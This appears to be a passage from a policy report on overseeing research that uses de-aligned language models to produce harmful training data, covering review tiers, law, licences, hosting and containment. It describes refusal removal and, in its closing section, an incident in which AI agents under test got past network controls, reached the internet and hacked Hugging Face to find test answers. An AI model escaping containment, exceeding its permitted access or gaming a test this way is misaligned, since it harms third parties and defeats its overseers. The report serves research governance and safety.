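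Early applicants also tended to name a risk and then explain why it was unlikely, so the organisers required applicants to describe what they would do about it. An application form for de-aligned models should do the same, because applicants could easily note that anyone can download such a model and consider the risk no further.

Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that awards the grants, reports that the review had covered more than 160 proposals by November 2024. Deliberate misuse came up in 61 per cent of the institute's projects. In one, a team planning a tool to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic realised from examples in the form that someone could use it to find poisons. The panel wanted stronger precautions than the team proposed. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, decided that existing guidance was inadequate and returned to the panel,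 which began work on its own guidance. A panel of generalists can evidently recognise a serious hazard, but it may need specialists to say what to do about it.

The review is still in use, and Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* lists the review's recommendations among the selection criteria. Other funders have been less demanding. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that funders' questions about a project's impact usually concern its benefits, which gives applicants little reason to mention harms. A 2022 law directs the US National Science Foundation to consider safety and security when it evaluates proposals, and NSF later asked researchers how to do this.

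### Developers and government institutes

Large developers have the most practical experience, since some of them already run helpful-only models and handle the output. A company's internal board can also stop a project quickly if management supports it. But its independence is weak, because its members work for the company that wants the results. Internal review can still be broad. Bernstein and colleagues praise a programme that Microsoft Research set up in 2013, which considers effects on communities and societies as well as individuals. A company board reviews the company's own work, so a university team would normally need to collaborate with the company to benefit from it.

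*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) describes how, over the past five years, governments around the world have backed AI safety institutes or similar programmes to understand dual-use risks and prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading. Their tests of open models can help a reviewer estimate what outsiders can already do. But these institutes mainly assess models, and a university should not expect one to rule on a research proposal. They would be most useful as advisers on cyberattacks and weapons, where a local committee may not know which details are sensitive.

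Conferences can reject papers on ethical grounds, but only after the team has generated the text. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS rejected a paper on these grounds once in 2021.

| Body | Can it consider misuse of model output? | Relevant expertise | Independence | Power to stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-subjects board | Rarely | Consent and privacy, often little computing | Fairly good | Strong, but only over studies with subjects |
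| Biosafety or dual-use committee | Rarely, unless the project includes laboratory work | Biology and its misuse | Fairly good | Strong within biology |
| Funder-linked review | Yes | Broad, with gaps in specialist subjects | Good | Can advise the funder to withhold money |
| Developer's internal board | Yes, for the company's own projects | Very strong on models | Weak | Strong if management agrees |
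| Government AI institute | Yes, as an adviser | Strong on models and security | Good | Usually none over a university project |

None of these bodies is good enough on all four counts to review projects alone. A university would probably do best to set up its own small committee that covers funded and unfunded work, uses a form like Stanford's and seeks outside advice on the most dangerous subjects. The committee would need written powers to require changes, refuse a project and suspend one already under way. Human-subjects boards have all these powers, and under the Common Rule no university official may approve a study that the board has not approved. A new committee should have the same protection, because otherwise a senior professor could appeal its decisions to the dean.

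### Four hazard tiers

The committee would waste most of its time if it reviewed projects involving insults as strictly as projects involving nerve agents. The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme avoided this by reviewing proposals in stages, as *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* explains. Every applicant filled in a checklist, two or more outside experts screened the proposals that needed it, and only serious or complex cases got a full assessment.

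The scheme below applies the same idea to projects that generate harmful text. It is this report's own synthesis, not an existing standard, and its time limits are judgements about what is workable.

| Tier | Typical output | Who decides | Evidence required | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Offensive but harmless to know | Insults, hate speech, crude propaganda | Nobody, because the team only registers | One page on the model, the subjects, the number of answers, who will read them and when the team will delete them | The team can start once it has registered |
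| 2. Fraud and ordinary cyber misuse | Scam scripts, phishing emails, simple malicious code | One trained reviewer from outside the team | The same page, a small pilot without a de-aligned model, the closest public equivalent and a limit on the number of answers | 10 working days |
| 3. Serious cyber and weapons content | Working attacks on unpatched software, partial instructions for a chemical or biological weapon | The full committee, with two outside members and a specialist in the subject | All of the above, results from a milder subject, a written estimate of marginal risk and a tested containment plan | 30 working days |
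| 4. Not to be generated | Sexual abuse material involving children, complete weapons instructions that an expert has checked | Nobody can approve it | No evidence is enough, but the team may submit a redesigned project | A reply within 2 working days |

The applicant chooses a tier by asking what new things a stranger could do with the output. A racist joke gives its reader no new ability. A thief could use a phishing email, but one theft does limited damage, and the thief could have written a similar email without the output. A working attack on an unpatched software flaw could do great damage before anyone stops it.

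The subject alone doesn't always determine a project's tier. Hate speech belongs in tier 1, but a team that keeps rewriting it until it gets past a real platform's filters should apply under tier 2, because a harasser could use the result. Malicious code belongs in tier 3 if it could disable a hospital. A project that covers several subjects should go in the highest tier that applies, unless the team can separate the dangerous part and start on the rest.

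A project should also move up a tier if its base model is clearly stronger than the de-aligned models already in circulation. If specialists will pick out the most convincing fraud scripts for a dataset, the project can stay in tier 2, but the reviewer should require tighter containment for the finished dataset.

Tier 1 projects need no approval, but filling in the form can still lead a team to ask whether it needs a de-aligned model. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) prompted nine models for text about 34 identity groups and had an automated judge label the replies. One unaltered model with 7 billion parameters produced 1,253 replies labelled as hateful out of 1,836, mostly with the help of jailbreak prompts. A team that wants ordinary hate speech may therefore be able to use an unaltered model.

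In tier 2, the reviewer should be able to approve a project or pass it to the full committee, but not refuse it. This prevents one person's dislike of a subject from blocking a project. The Common Rule has the same arrangement for expedited review. If the reviewer doesn't act within the ten days, the chair should decide within two more. In tier 3, a missed deadline should never count as permission.

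The committee should review tier 3 projects every six months. It could relax its conditions if a public equivalent has appeared, or tighten them if the team's model has turned out more capable than expected.

Tier 4 includes complete, expert-checked weapons instructions because a leak could contribute to mass deaths and nobody could reverse it. A classifier does have to recognise correct instructions as well as flawed ones, but a team can train it on incomplete answers and ask an organisation that already holds the dangerous material to run the final test, much as Suriyakumar and colleagues did with abuse-specialised image models. The quick reply gives the team time to redesign the project.

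### Checking the work afterwards

Applicants will sometimes choose the wrong tier, and reviewers will sometimes miss the mistake. *The Menlo Report* warns that boards with little computing knowledge may exempt risky work or send it down a faster track. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) complain that some researchers in medical and social research treat approval as a "tick box" exercise, and they propose adding a retrospective review.

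For tiers 1 and 2, this could be as simple as having a reviewer read 50 randomly chosen answers from a sample of projects. If 5 per cent of a project's answers belonged in a higher tier, the chance of finding at least one would be:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92, or 92 per cent

If only 1 per cent did, the chance would fall to about 39 per cent. The check would therefore catch a project that had drifted into a more dangerous subject but could easily miss a few bad answers, so teams should have to stop and report those themselves.

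### The burden on small groups

Hobbyists were recently posting more than 300 newly altered models a month without asking anyone, so a doctoral student might reasonably resent waiting up to ten working days to use one. The paperwork also takes research time away from a three-person lab, which lacks the staff a large company has to handle it. Sri Ramulu and colleagues cite earlier findings that review boards can be slow and expensive, and point out that some countries have no equivalent board.

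Exempting low-risk projects would save the most time, but researchers would then decide for themselves whether they were exempt. The Linux team did not realise that it was experimenting on people, so an exemption that depended on its own judgement would have let it carry on. Registration takes a few minutes longer but leaves a record, which allows someone to notice a mistake. The university can also use the record to warn everyone who uses a particular model if a problem emerges.

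Shared committees would help colleges with only one or two such projects a year. Under the Common Rule, most federally funded studies involving several US institutions must already use a single human-subjects board, and other studies may share one. A group of universities could likewise share a committee for AI projects, and would find it easier than a single college would to recruit a weapons specialist. A distant committee would know less about who has access to the lab's servers, so each college should still name a local person to check containment.

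To estimate roughly how much time the tiers could save, suppose that a shared committee handles 40 projects a year, and that a tier 1 form takes 15 minutes of staff time, a tier 2 review takes three hours, and a tier 3 review takes five people six hours each. These numbers are illustrative.

| Tier | Projects | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 36 |
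| 3 | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| All | 40 | | 132.25 |

Sending all 40 projects to the full committee would take 1,200 hours, about nine times as long as reviewing them in tiers. With tiers, three projects take up more than two thirds of the review time, and most applicants never meet the committee.

The comparison with hobbyists is a strong argument against making anyone wait for permission to run a small, popular model. It is a much weaker argument against reviewing a project that would produce something hobbyists seldom make, such as a large set of weapons-related answers or a dataset that paid specialists have sorted. A university can afford the experts and computers for such work, and a thief would gain more from stealing the result.

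A light review process can become heavy if the committee keeps adding questions. None of the Stanford researchers whom Bernstein and colleagues interviewed wanted the roughly one-page statement to be shorter, but nearly all said they would not have had time for a more burdensome process.

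## What law, licences and hosting platforms allow

A committee's approval does not protect a team from prosecution or from a claim that it breached a licence. The reviewer has to check separately whether the project is legal. Few laws mention de-aligned models, so legality depends mostly on what the team generates, where it works and who it shares the results with.

The table gives the usual position in two countries. It omits many exceptions, and a university's lawyers should confirm the details for any project in tier 3.

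| Content | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse images of children | Crime to make or possess, with no research exemption | Crime to make, with a narrow defence for possession |
| Written sexual abuse material | Crime to distribute if obscene | Crime to possess if it gives advice on abusing children, unless there is a legitimate reason |
| Information useful to terrorists | Usually legal to hold, but a crime to pass on for use in violence | Crime to hold without a reasonable excuse, which can include academic research |
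| Fraud scripts and malicious code | Usually legal to hold, but a crime to use | Sometimes a crime to make or supply, depending on purpose and knowledge |
| Insults and hate speech | Mostly protected speech | Sometimes a crime to publish |

Purpose matters in several of these rows. Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, for example, a person commits a crime by making something they intend for use in fraud or know is designed for it. A scam email written to train a filter is not designed for fraud, but it may read exactly like one that is. If the police ask why the team wrote it, a dated application and a committee's approval are good evidence, which is a practical reason to register even a low-risk project.

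### Child sexual abuse material

A research purpose is generally no defence to making sexual abuse images of children. US federal law covers photographs, video and computer-generated images that look real, and a separate statute covers obscene drawings. Neither exempts researchers, so Suriyakumar and colleagues had to identify models specialised in making such images without generating any images themselves.

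The law on text is less uniform. US child-pornography statutes apply only to visual material, but obscenity law also covers writing, and courts have convicted people for distributing stories about child sexual abuse. A work with serious scientific value is not legally obscene, so a researcher could argue that the text is lawful, but reviewers should not let a team risk having to test that argument in court.

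Some countries' laws on child sexual abuse material also cover text. Canada's definition includes certain written material, but its law has a defence for legitimate scientific purposes that pose no undue risk of harm. Australian federal law exempts scientific research only if a minister has approved it in writing. In England and Wales, possessing written advice on how to sexually abuse a child is a separate crime, though the accused can argue that they had a legitimate reason.

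That defence also exists in the UK for possessing abuse images, but not for making them. Downloading an image can count as making it, so the defence would rarely help a team that collects such material online, and it would not help one that generates it. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), which concerned a university lecturer, the High Court said that judges should be sceptical when a defendant claims to be a researcher.

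In November 2025 the UK government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether a model can produce abuse images. Without that permission, a developer testing its own safeguards risks committing a crime by generating such images.

Under the scheme, ministers must choose the testers and set conditions, so the legislation alone authorises nobody. A reviewer should treat a project as unauthorised unless the applicant can produce an authorisation that is in force, names the institution and covers the planned work. The government also presented the scheme as a way to test models, which is different from building a training set for a classifier.

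Organisations that make generous allowances for research still make none for child sexual abuse material. C4ADS's *Acceptable Use Policy and Prohibited Content* (2026), which governs a database for investigators, exempts people who collect or analyse harmful material in good faith for a legitimate investigation in the public interest, but excludes child sexual abuse material from that exemption.

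A team has to enforce the exclusion as well as promise it, because a de-aligned model may produce child exploitation content if asked. The law firm Akerman reports that an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 did so in a newspaper's test in May 2026. An applicant should therefore explain how the team will keep the subject out of its prompts and whom it will call if the material appears anyway. The obvious choice is the university's lawyers, who should be called before anyone copies or forwards the file.

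### Terrorism and weapons

In the UK, it is a crime to collect or possess information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Since 2019 the statute has named academic research as an example of a reasonable excuse for doing so. This excuse is easier to establish for a registered university project than for a student who keeps bomb-making instructions on a laptop and says only afterwards that they were for research. A company's safety team may not be able to call its work academic, in which case it would need a different excuse.

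Sharing falls under a different law, the Terrorism Act 2006, which makes it a crime to circulate a terrorist publication with intent to encourage or help terrorism, or while being reckless about whether it does so. A team with a reasonable excuse for holding a dataset could still break this law by sending it to people it has not checked.

US law restricts speech less. Teaching someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing instructions, is a federal crime only if the person doing so intends the information to be used in a violent federal crime or knows that a particular recipient plans to use it that way. A researcher who trains a classifier has no such intention. Careless researchers are therefore largely unrestricted by the law, even when the instructions are very dangerous, so the committee has to require them to be careful.

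Nuclear weapons are an exception. Officials have long interpreted the Atomic Energy Act as restricting information on weapon design from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen produces it without using any secrets. Under that interpretation, which the courts have never fully settled, a model's output could be restricted data before anyone has read it. The hazard tiers already forbid complete, expert-checked weapons instructions, and a university should also exclude partial instructions for nuclear weapons unless the government has agreed to the work.

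### Export controls

Export controls are federal rules on what goods and information may leave the country. Cremean (2026) explains that they can restrict the transfer of AI-related information to foreign people as well as foreign countries. For example, showing controlled technical information to a foreign student in an American laboratory can count as an export to the student's country.

Most university research is exempt from these export rules because the researchers intend to publish it. The exemption for "fundamental research" covers results that scientists ordinarily share with their field and have not agreed to keep secret. It may not cover harmful completions that a classifier project withholds for safety, because the team does not intend to publish them. This hardly matters for fraud scripts, which export rules are unlikely to restrict. For detailed text on pathogens, chemical agents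 or military technology, the university's export office should decide whether a foreign colleague can have access.

These rules can hinder safety work. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that regulations meant to stop the spread of bioweapons may be making bioweapons more likely. An international team that cannot legally look at its own test results will either do less testing or stop asking what the rules are.

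A US rule of January 2025 controlled the export of some closed models' weights, but *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that it made a broad exception for weights that anyone can download. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule, but the department can still act quickly. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how, on 12 June 2026, the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two new models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

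A similar order would have little effect on an open model that people have already downloaded. Khawam argues that controls can still work, but only at points in the chain that somebody controls.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has two exemptions that a classifier project might use. One covers models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before a product goes on the market.

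A university that de-aligns a model, keeps it private and studies the results should fit the first exemption. A company that trains a commercial filter may rely on the second during development, but not once it sells the filter. The second exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, so a team should get advice before trying its filter on live users. Neither exemption overrides other law, so the team must still obey each country's criminal law, as well as data-protection rules if its data includes real people's messages.

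Someone who uploads the altered model might also become the "provider" of a general-purpose model, with duties to document it. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

Ordinary alterations come nowhere near this. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at 6 × parameters × tokens. For a model of 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens:

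- original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- one third of that: 2.4 × 10²³ operations
- retraining on 1.5 million tokens: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁶) ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁶ operations

The retraining falls below the threshold by a factor of more than three million, and refusal ablation usually takes even less computation. A computing threshold makes sense for finding people who have effectively built a new model, but it is a poor guide to danger here, because removing refusals changes a model's behaviour a great deal with almost no computation.

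### US policy on open-weight models

No US federal rule appears to specifically regulate the removal of refusals. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reported in September that no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models in the first place.

The closest thing to a federal regime is a voluntary framework. According to Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary, President Trump created it through an executive order signed on 2 June 2026 to give the government early access to certain advanced models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, and that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

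Officials soon began to reconsider the exemption for open models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that they told AI companies on 4 August they were considering ending it, and nine days later PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) described the White House as preparing to do so. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had finalised the framework in August but had not published it. Until it does, outsiders cannot check whether open models are still exempt.

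This uncertainty makes little difference to a classifier project, because the framework is voluntary and concerns developers who are about to release powerful new models. It places no duty on a university that edits an older model.

Possible restrictions on Chinese models matter more, because many good open models are Chinese. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) recounts reports from July that the administration was considering a ban on using them in the United States. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, replied in an open letter that open models let universities and small firms build on advanced AI without paying the highest prices. An article in Lawfare mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying sanctions are "on the table". In early December the software industry was still asking lawmakers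 to keep open models available (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a reasonable position between a ban and an exemption. It calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks like anyone else. This duty would fall on the company that releases a model. It could make refusals harder to remove from future models, but it would not affect models already in circulation.

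Any restriction would also face a constitutional challenge. Lawyers do not know whether model weights count as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether a government could implement a ban on open weights at all.

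For a two-year project, a reviewer only needs to ask what the team would do if its base model became illegal to use, and whether another model would work nearly as well. They don't have to predict whether the law will change.

### Model licences

A licence can forbid uses of a model that the law allows. Developers often publish an acceptable-use policy, which is a list of banned uses. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that developers make these policies binding by writing them into the terms of service for a hosted model or the licence for a downloadable one.

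Running the model privately does not avoid the policy. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) applies to research and to people who host the company's weights on their own machines. For a classifier project, clauses of three sorts can cause trouble:

- **Banned content.** Many policies forbid generating fraud, malicious code or weapons information, often without mentioning research.
- **Banned alterations.** Meta's policy for Llama 3.2, from 2024, forbids intentionally removing safety measures. Refusal ablation does exactly that.
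- **Limits on output.** The original Llama 3 licence did not let people use the model's output to improve other language models. Many safety classifiers are themselves language models, so the clause could have ruled out training one on the output. Meta relaxed it in the next version.

Some developers allow exceptions on request. An early version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibited users from circumventing safeguards unless they belonged to an official testing team or otherwise had the company's "official blessing". Emailing to ask for permission takes little effort, though a small team may never get a reply.

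Choosing a different model is usually simpler. Many capable open models have permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which allow any use, subject to conditions like keeping the copyright notice. An applicant who wants a model with a restrictive licence should explain why a permissively licensed one would not do.

It is hard to say how much a breach would matter in practice. Stanford CRFM describes enforcement as uneven, and a developer would gain little from suing a university over a private research copy, so the risk of a lawsuit is probably small. It is also unclear whether copyright protects model weights, though a contract might bind the user anyway. Even if nobody sues, the university would have to defend a project that broke terms it had accepted, and a journal might decline the paper. The reviewer should therefore record the licence and the relevant clauses before work starts.

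### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed two safe harbours for people who test AI models in good faith. A legal one would stop developers from suing them, and a technical one would stop developers from closing their accounts. Testers need the second because a researcher checking whether a chatbot will give harmful answers looks just like someone who wants those answers. More than a hundred researchers signed a letter in support.

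Governments have not created a general protection of this kind. The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law, but this policy covers only one statute and does not prevent private lawsuits. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for research on AI trustworthiness. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from the platforms' control over access, which the exemption would not have changed.

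Developers have adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to take legal action against people who find security flaws and report them under the companies' rules. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks with its explicit permission, as it did when testing its classifiers. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes for others, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt.

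These protections help people who test somebody else's hosted model. They offer very little to a team that alters its own copy of an open model, because the team needs no account that a developer could close and does not break into anyone's computer. Such a team would benefit more from a research exception in the model's licence. Developers also cannot waive criminal law. An applicant who cites a safe harbour should name the promise, the company that made it and the activity it covers, because that activity is often different from the one the applicant proposes.

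### What Hugging Face allows

Hugging Face is the main site for sharing open models, and researchers download most of their de-aligned models from it. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) examined how the site applies its rules to the thousands of altered models it hosts.

The site's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. This rule depends on a model's purpose, and removing refusals does not by itself show that someone built the model for attacks. The developer of one refusal-removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the process only turns a model into "an answering machine". Under such a policy, whether a model stays on the site can depend on how its uploader describes it.

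Even on those terms, enforcement looks inconsistent. In early October, Hugging Face took down an altered GLM-5.3 whose title advertised it for cyberattacks. In November, the same uploader still had another altered GLM-5.3 on the site, available to users who accepted conditions. Other models openly marketed for attacks also remained, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

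Hosts also have different rules. Akerman reports that GitHub, where programmers share code, permits code that people could misuse, because such code has educational value and, in the company's view, benefits security research overall. One site can therefore allow a tool for removing refusals while another forbids some of the models people make with it.

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but told Stokel-Walker that giving everyone finished models is different. This is another reason to be stricter with a project that wants to upload its model than with one that keeps its model private.

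Because enforcement is uneven, a reviewer should not treat a model's presence on Hugging Face as evidence that anybody has checked or approved it. The site may also remove a model at any time, so a team that relies on one should record its exact version and digital fingerprint (a short code calculated from the file) to show later which model it used.

### Four ways to obtain a model

A team that needs a de-aligned model and may legally use one can alter a model itself, download one that someone else has altered, rent access to one or ask a developer for one. The choice affects whether anyone can later establish what the model was, what it wrote and who was responsible.

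| Route | Provenance | Logging | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a model in-house | Very good, because the team knows the base model and every change | Complete, if the team sets it up | Clear, since the university controls everything |
| Downloading an altered model | Often poor | Complete, if the team sets it up | Clear for the use, but not for the alteration |
| Renting access | Depends on the company's word | Depends on the company's defaults and the team's own records | Shared, and hard to check |
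| Vetted access from a developer | Good, though the developer may keep details private | Usually strong, because the developer also keeps records | Clear, if a written agreement sets it out |

Downloading a de-aligned model is the quickest way to obtain one, but it offers the weakest provenance. The uploader may be anonymous and may not disclose that they also trained the model on harmful material. Poor documentation is common even among ordinary models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 851,000 models on Hugging Face and found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. They also describe a growing layer of intermediaries who repackage and adapt other people's models. A file that has passed through two or three of them is difficult to trace.

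If the original developer's licence forbids removing safeguards, that condition normally still applies to an altered copy downloaded from a hosting platform, whatever licence the uploader lists there.

Altering a model in-house avoids most of these problems. The team can start from the developer's official file, record what it changed and compare the two versions. The method is published and costs little, so an applicant with any experience of language models cannot easily claim it is too hard. But nobody outside the team sees the work. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) points out that the developer of a hosted model can screen requests and shut down accounts. Nobody can do that with a copy on the team's own machine, so the university has to provide the supervision itself.

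Running a model in-house also prevents anyone else from interrupting the work. When an AI agent attacked Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's security staff first turned to a leading American model, which refused to help because it could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. They then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). The case supports private access to open models, but it does not show a need for de-aligned ones, because nothing in the company's account suggests that anyone had removed GLM-5.2's refusals.

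### A service that rents a de-aligned model

On 31 August 2026 a startup in Palo Alto began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. It advertised the model for offensive cyber work and for testing other AI systems. It also markets training data for safety classifiers. On its page for moderation teams, the startup argues, much as researchers in this field do, that ordinary models refuse to write examples of abuse, so the datasets are thin and the classifiers unreliable.

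A company spokesperson told Wright that its models will not write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, and they cannot make images or video. But the company's page for moderation teams lists "self-harm escalation" among the categories a customer can order. These may be compatible, since a conversation can show someone heading towards self-harm without describing the act. The page is also older than the new model. A customer would still need to ask the company what self-harm content it allows.

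Its critics object to the whole business. Wright calls it reckless to answer excessive refusals by removing all safeguards. The investor Ejaaz Amahadeen called the model a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market of companies selling the equivalent of jailbroken models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations found it alarming that American companies could sell dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

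These objections are strong against selling such a model to the public but weaker against a university's use of it, because the university's subscription does not give anyone else access to the model. The subscription does give money to a company whose other customers the university cannot identify, and a committee may reasonably dislike that.

The model's provenance is clearer than that of an anonymous download, because the company names the base model and the general method. The company also claims that the model keeps all of the original's reasoning and coding ability. Anthropic's tests of its own altered GLM-5.3 give this claim some support. Wright reports that the original scored about 90 per cent on three public tests of refusing dangerous requests and the altered copy scored 3, 2 and 12 per cent, with no significant loss of capability. But Anthropic tested a different copy, and edits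 to other models have lowered mathematics scores and shifted predictions. Customers also cannot inspect the weights or easily tell if the company replaces the model during a project.

By default, the company does not keep prompts or answers, according to its page for classifier builders, although it does keep operational data such as the time and size of each request. Not storing prompts and answers helps confidentiality because there are fewer copies to steal, but it also means the company could not show a later inquiry what the team had asked for. Customers can turn on a record of policy decisions, with a project label and a reason for each. A university that rents access should require that record and keep its own complete log of prompts and answers.

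Large developers, by contrast, monitor their hosted services for misuse. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to do this, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Researchers who use these services get more oversight and are more likely to lose their accounts.

### Vetted access from a developer

In principle, the best source is a developer that lends its own helpful-only model to researchers it has vetted. The model would be more capable than most altered ones, both sides could keep logs, and the researchers would never hold the weights. The two sides could also agree in writing who is responsible for a leak.

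In practice, few outsiders can get access to helpful-only models. Developers have given them to government testing institutes, and some run programmes that offer vetted security specialists more permissive models. Their programmes for academics more often provide free or cheaper use of the ordinary model, which still refuses some requests. A university team should ask for helpful-only access, particularly for a tier 3 project, but should not design a project that depends on getting it.

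A developer that grants this kind of access might want to see results before publication, which is awkward if the team plans to compare its classifier with the developer's. The developer can also withdraw the model without notice, as Anthropic's customers found in June. The agreement should therefore let the team publish unfavourable results and, if access ends, keep the data it has already generated.

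For most tier 2 projects, altering a small, permissively licensed model in-house is probably the best choice. This gives the clearest provenance, and holding the model adds almost no risk because similar ones are already public. Downloading a well-documented altered model is also acceptable if the team can check it against the original. For a tier 3 project, the committee should prefer vetted access or a partner that already holds the dangerous material, and should ask for written evidence that the team has tried to secure either arrangement. Renting from a commercial service suits short projects on milder subjects, where the team wants a few hundred examples and has no reason to keep a model afterwards.

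## Keeping the model and its output contained

A team with a de-aligned model has to contain its weights, the harmful text it writes and any actions it can take. Someone who steals the weights can keep asking the model new questions. Stolen text contains only the answers the team has already generated, but anyone can read it without the hardware needed to run the model. If other software carries out the model's commands, the model can do damage even if nothing is stolen.

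### Text generators and agents

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, somebody adds a program that carries out the commands in that text and returns the results to the model, which then writes the next command. The program may let the model run code, browse the web or send email. Without such a program, a command to delete a company's files does nothing unless a person runs it, but an agent with access to those files may delete them before anyone has read the command.

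A classifier that judges answers trains on text, so the team can run the de-aligned model without tools or a network connection. A reviewer can check this by asking what software receives the model's output, which should be a program that only saves the text to a file. A classifier for misbehaving agents may need records of agents at work, but the team can often use simulated tools that return invented results.

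Careless handling of a model's output can still cause harm. An annotator might click a working link in a phishing email, or a student might run generated malicious code to see whether it works. Saving the output as plain text, without clickable links, makes an accidental click less likely. Running the code is a separate experiment that needs its own approval and a disposable machine with no network access. Some file formats for downloaded weights can also hold code that runs when someone opens the file, so a team should use a format that stores only data.

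### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, many AI agents, all of them OpenAI's, attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well its models could hack. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers.

These were OpenAI's own frontier models working as agents, not altered open-weight text generators. The main one was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals of hacking requests to see what they could do at their best, and had left off other safeguards that customers' versions have. A text generator with no tools or network connection could not have done what these models did.

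The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and the staff on call advise that the test can continue |
| 5–7 July | Staff open a security incident, make repairs and restart the tests |
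| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two incidents and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
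| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model |

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did and, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, reported it to law enforcement before knowing the source. OpenAI discovered its own role partly by luck, because the alert that led to the discovery concerned activity that had played no part in the break-in.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked the systems of four other services. OpenAI (2026) described a narrower breach, in which the agents entered one account on each of four services and only read information in two of them.

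Reduced refusals were only part of the cause. Of the 898 test exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the exercises the agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up on an impossible task, and they had no approved way to stop. OpenAI later found that restoring the instructions and surrounding software that customers' versions use could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A team that switches off one safeguard for research should therefore check which others it has lost.

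OpenAI also missed chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May and again on 27 June, somebody saw part of what was happening, but the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not understand how much the agents were communicating.

The company's reforms dealt with both problems. It paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It began running risky code in separate virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network control. It also extended its monitoring of the models' written reasoning to many more tests, and started writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and approve a restart. Staff should pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

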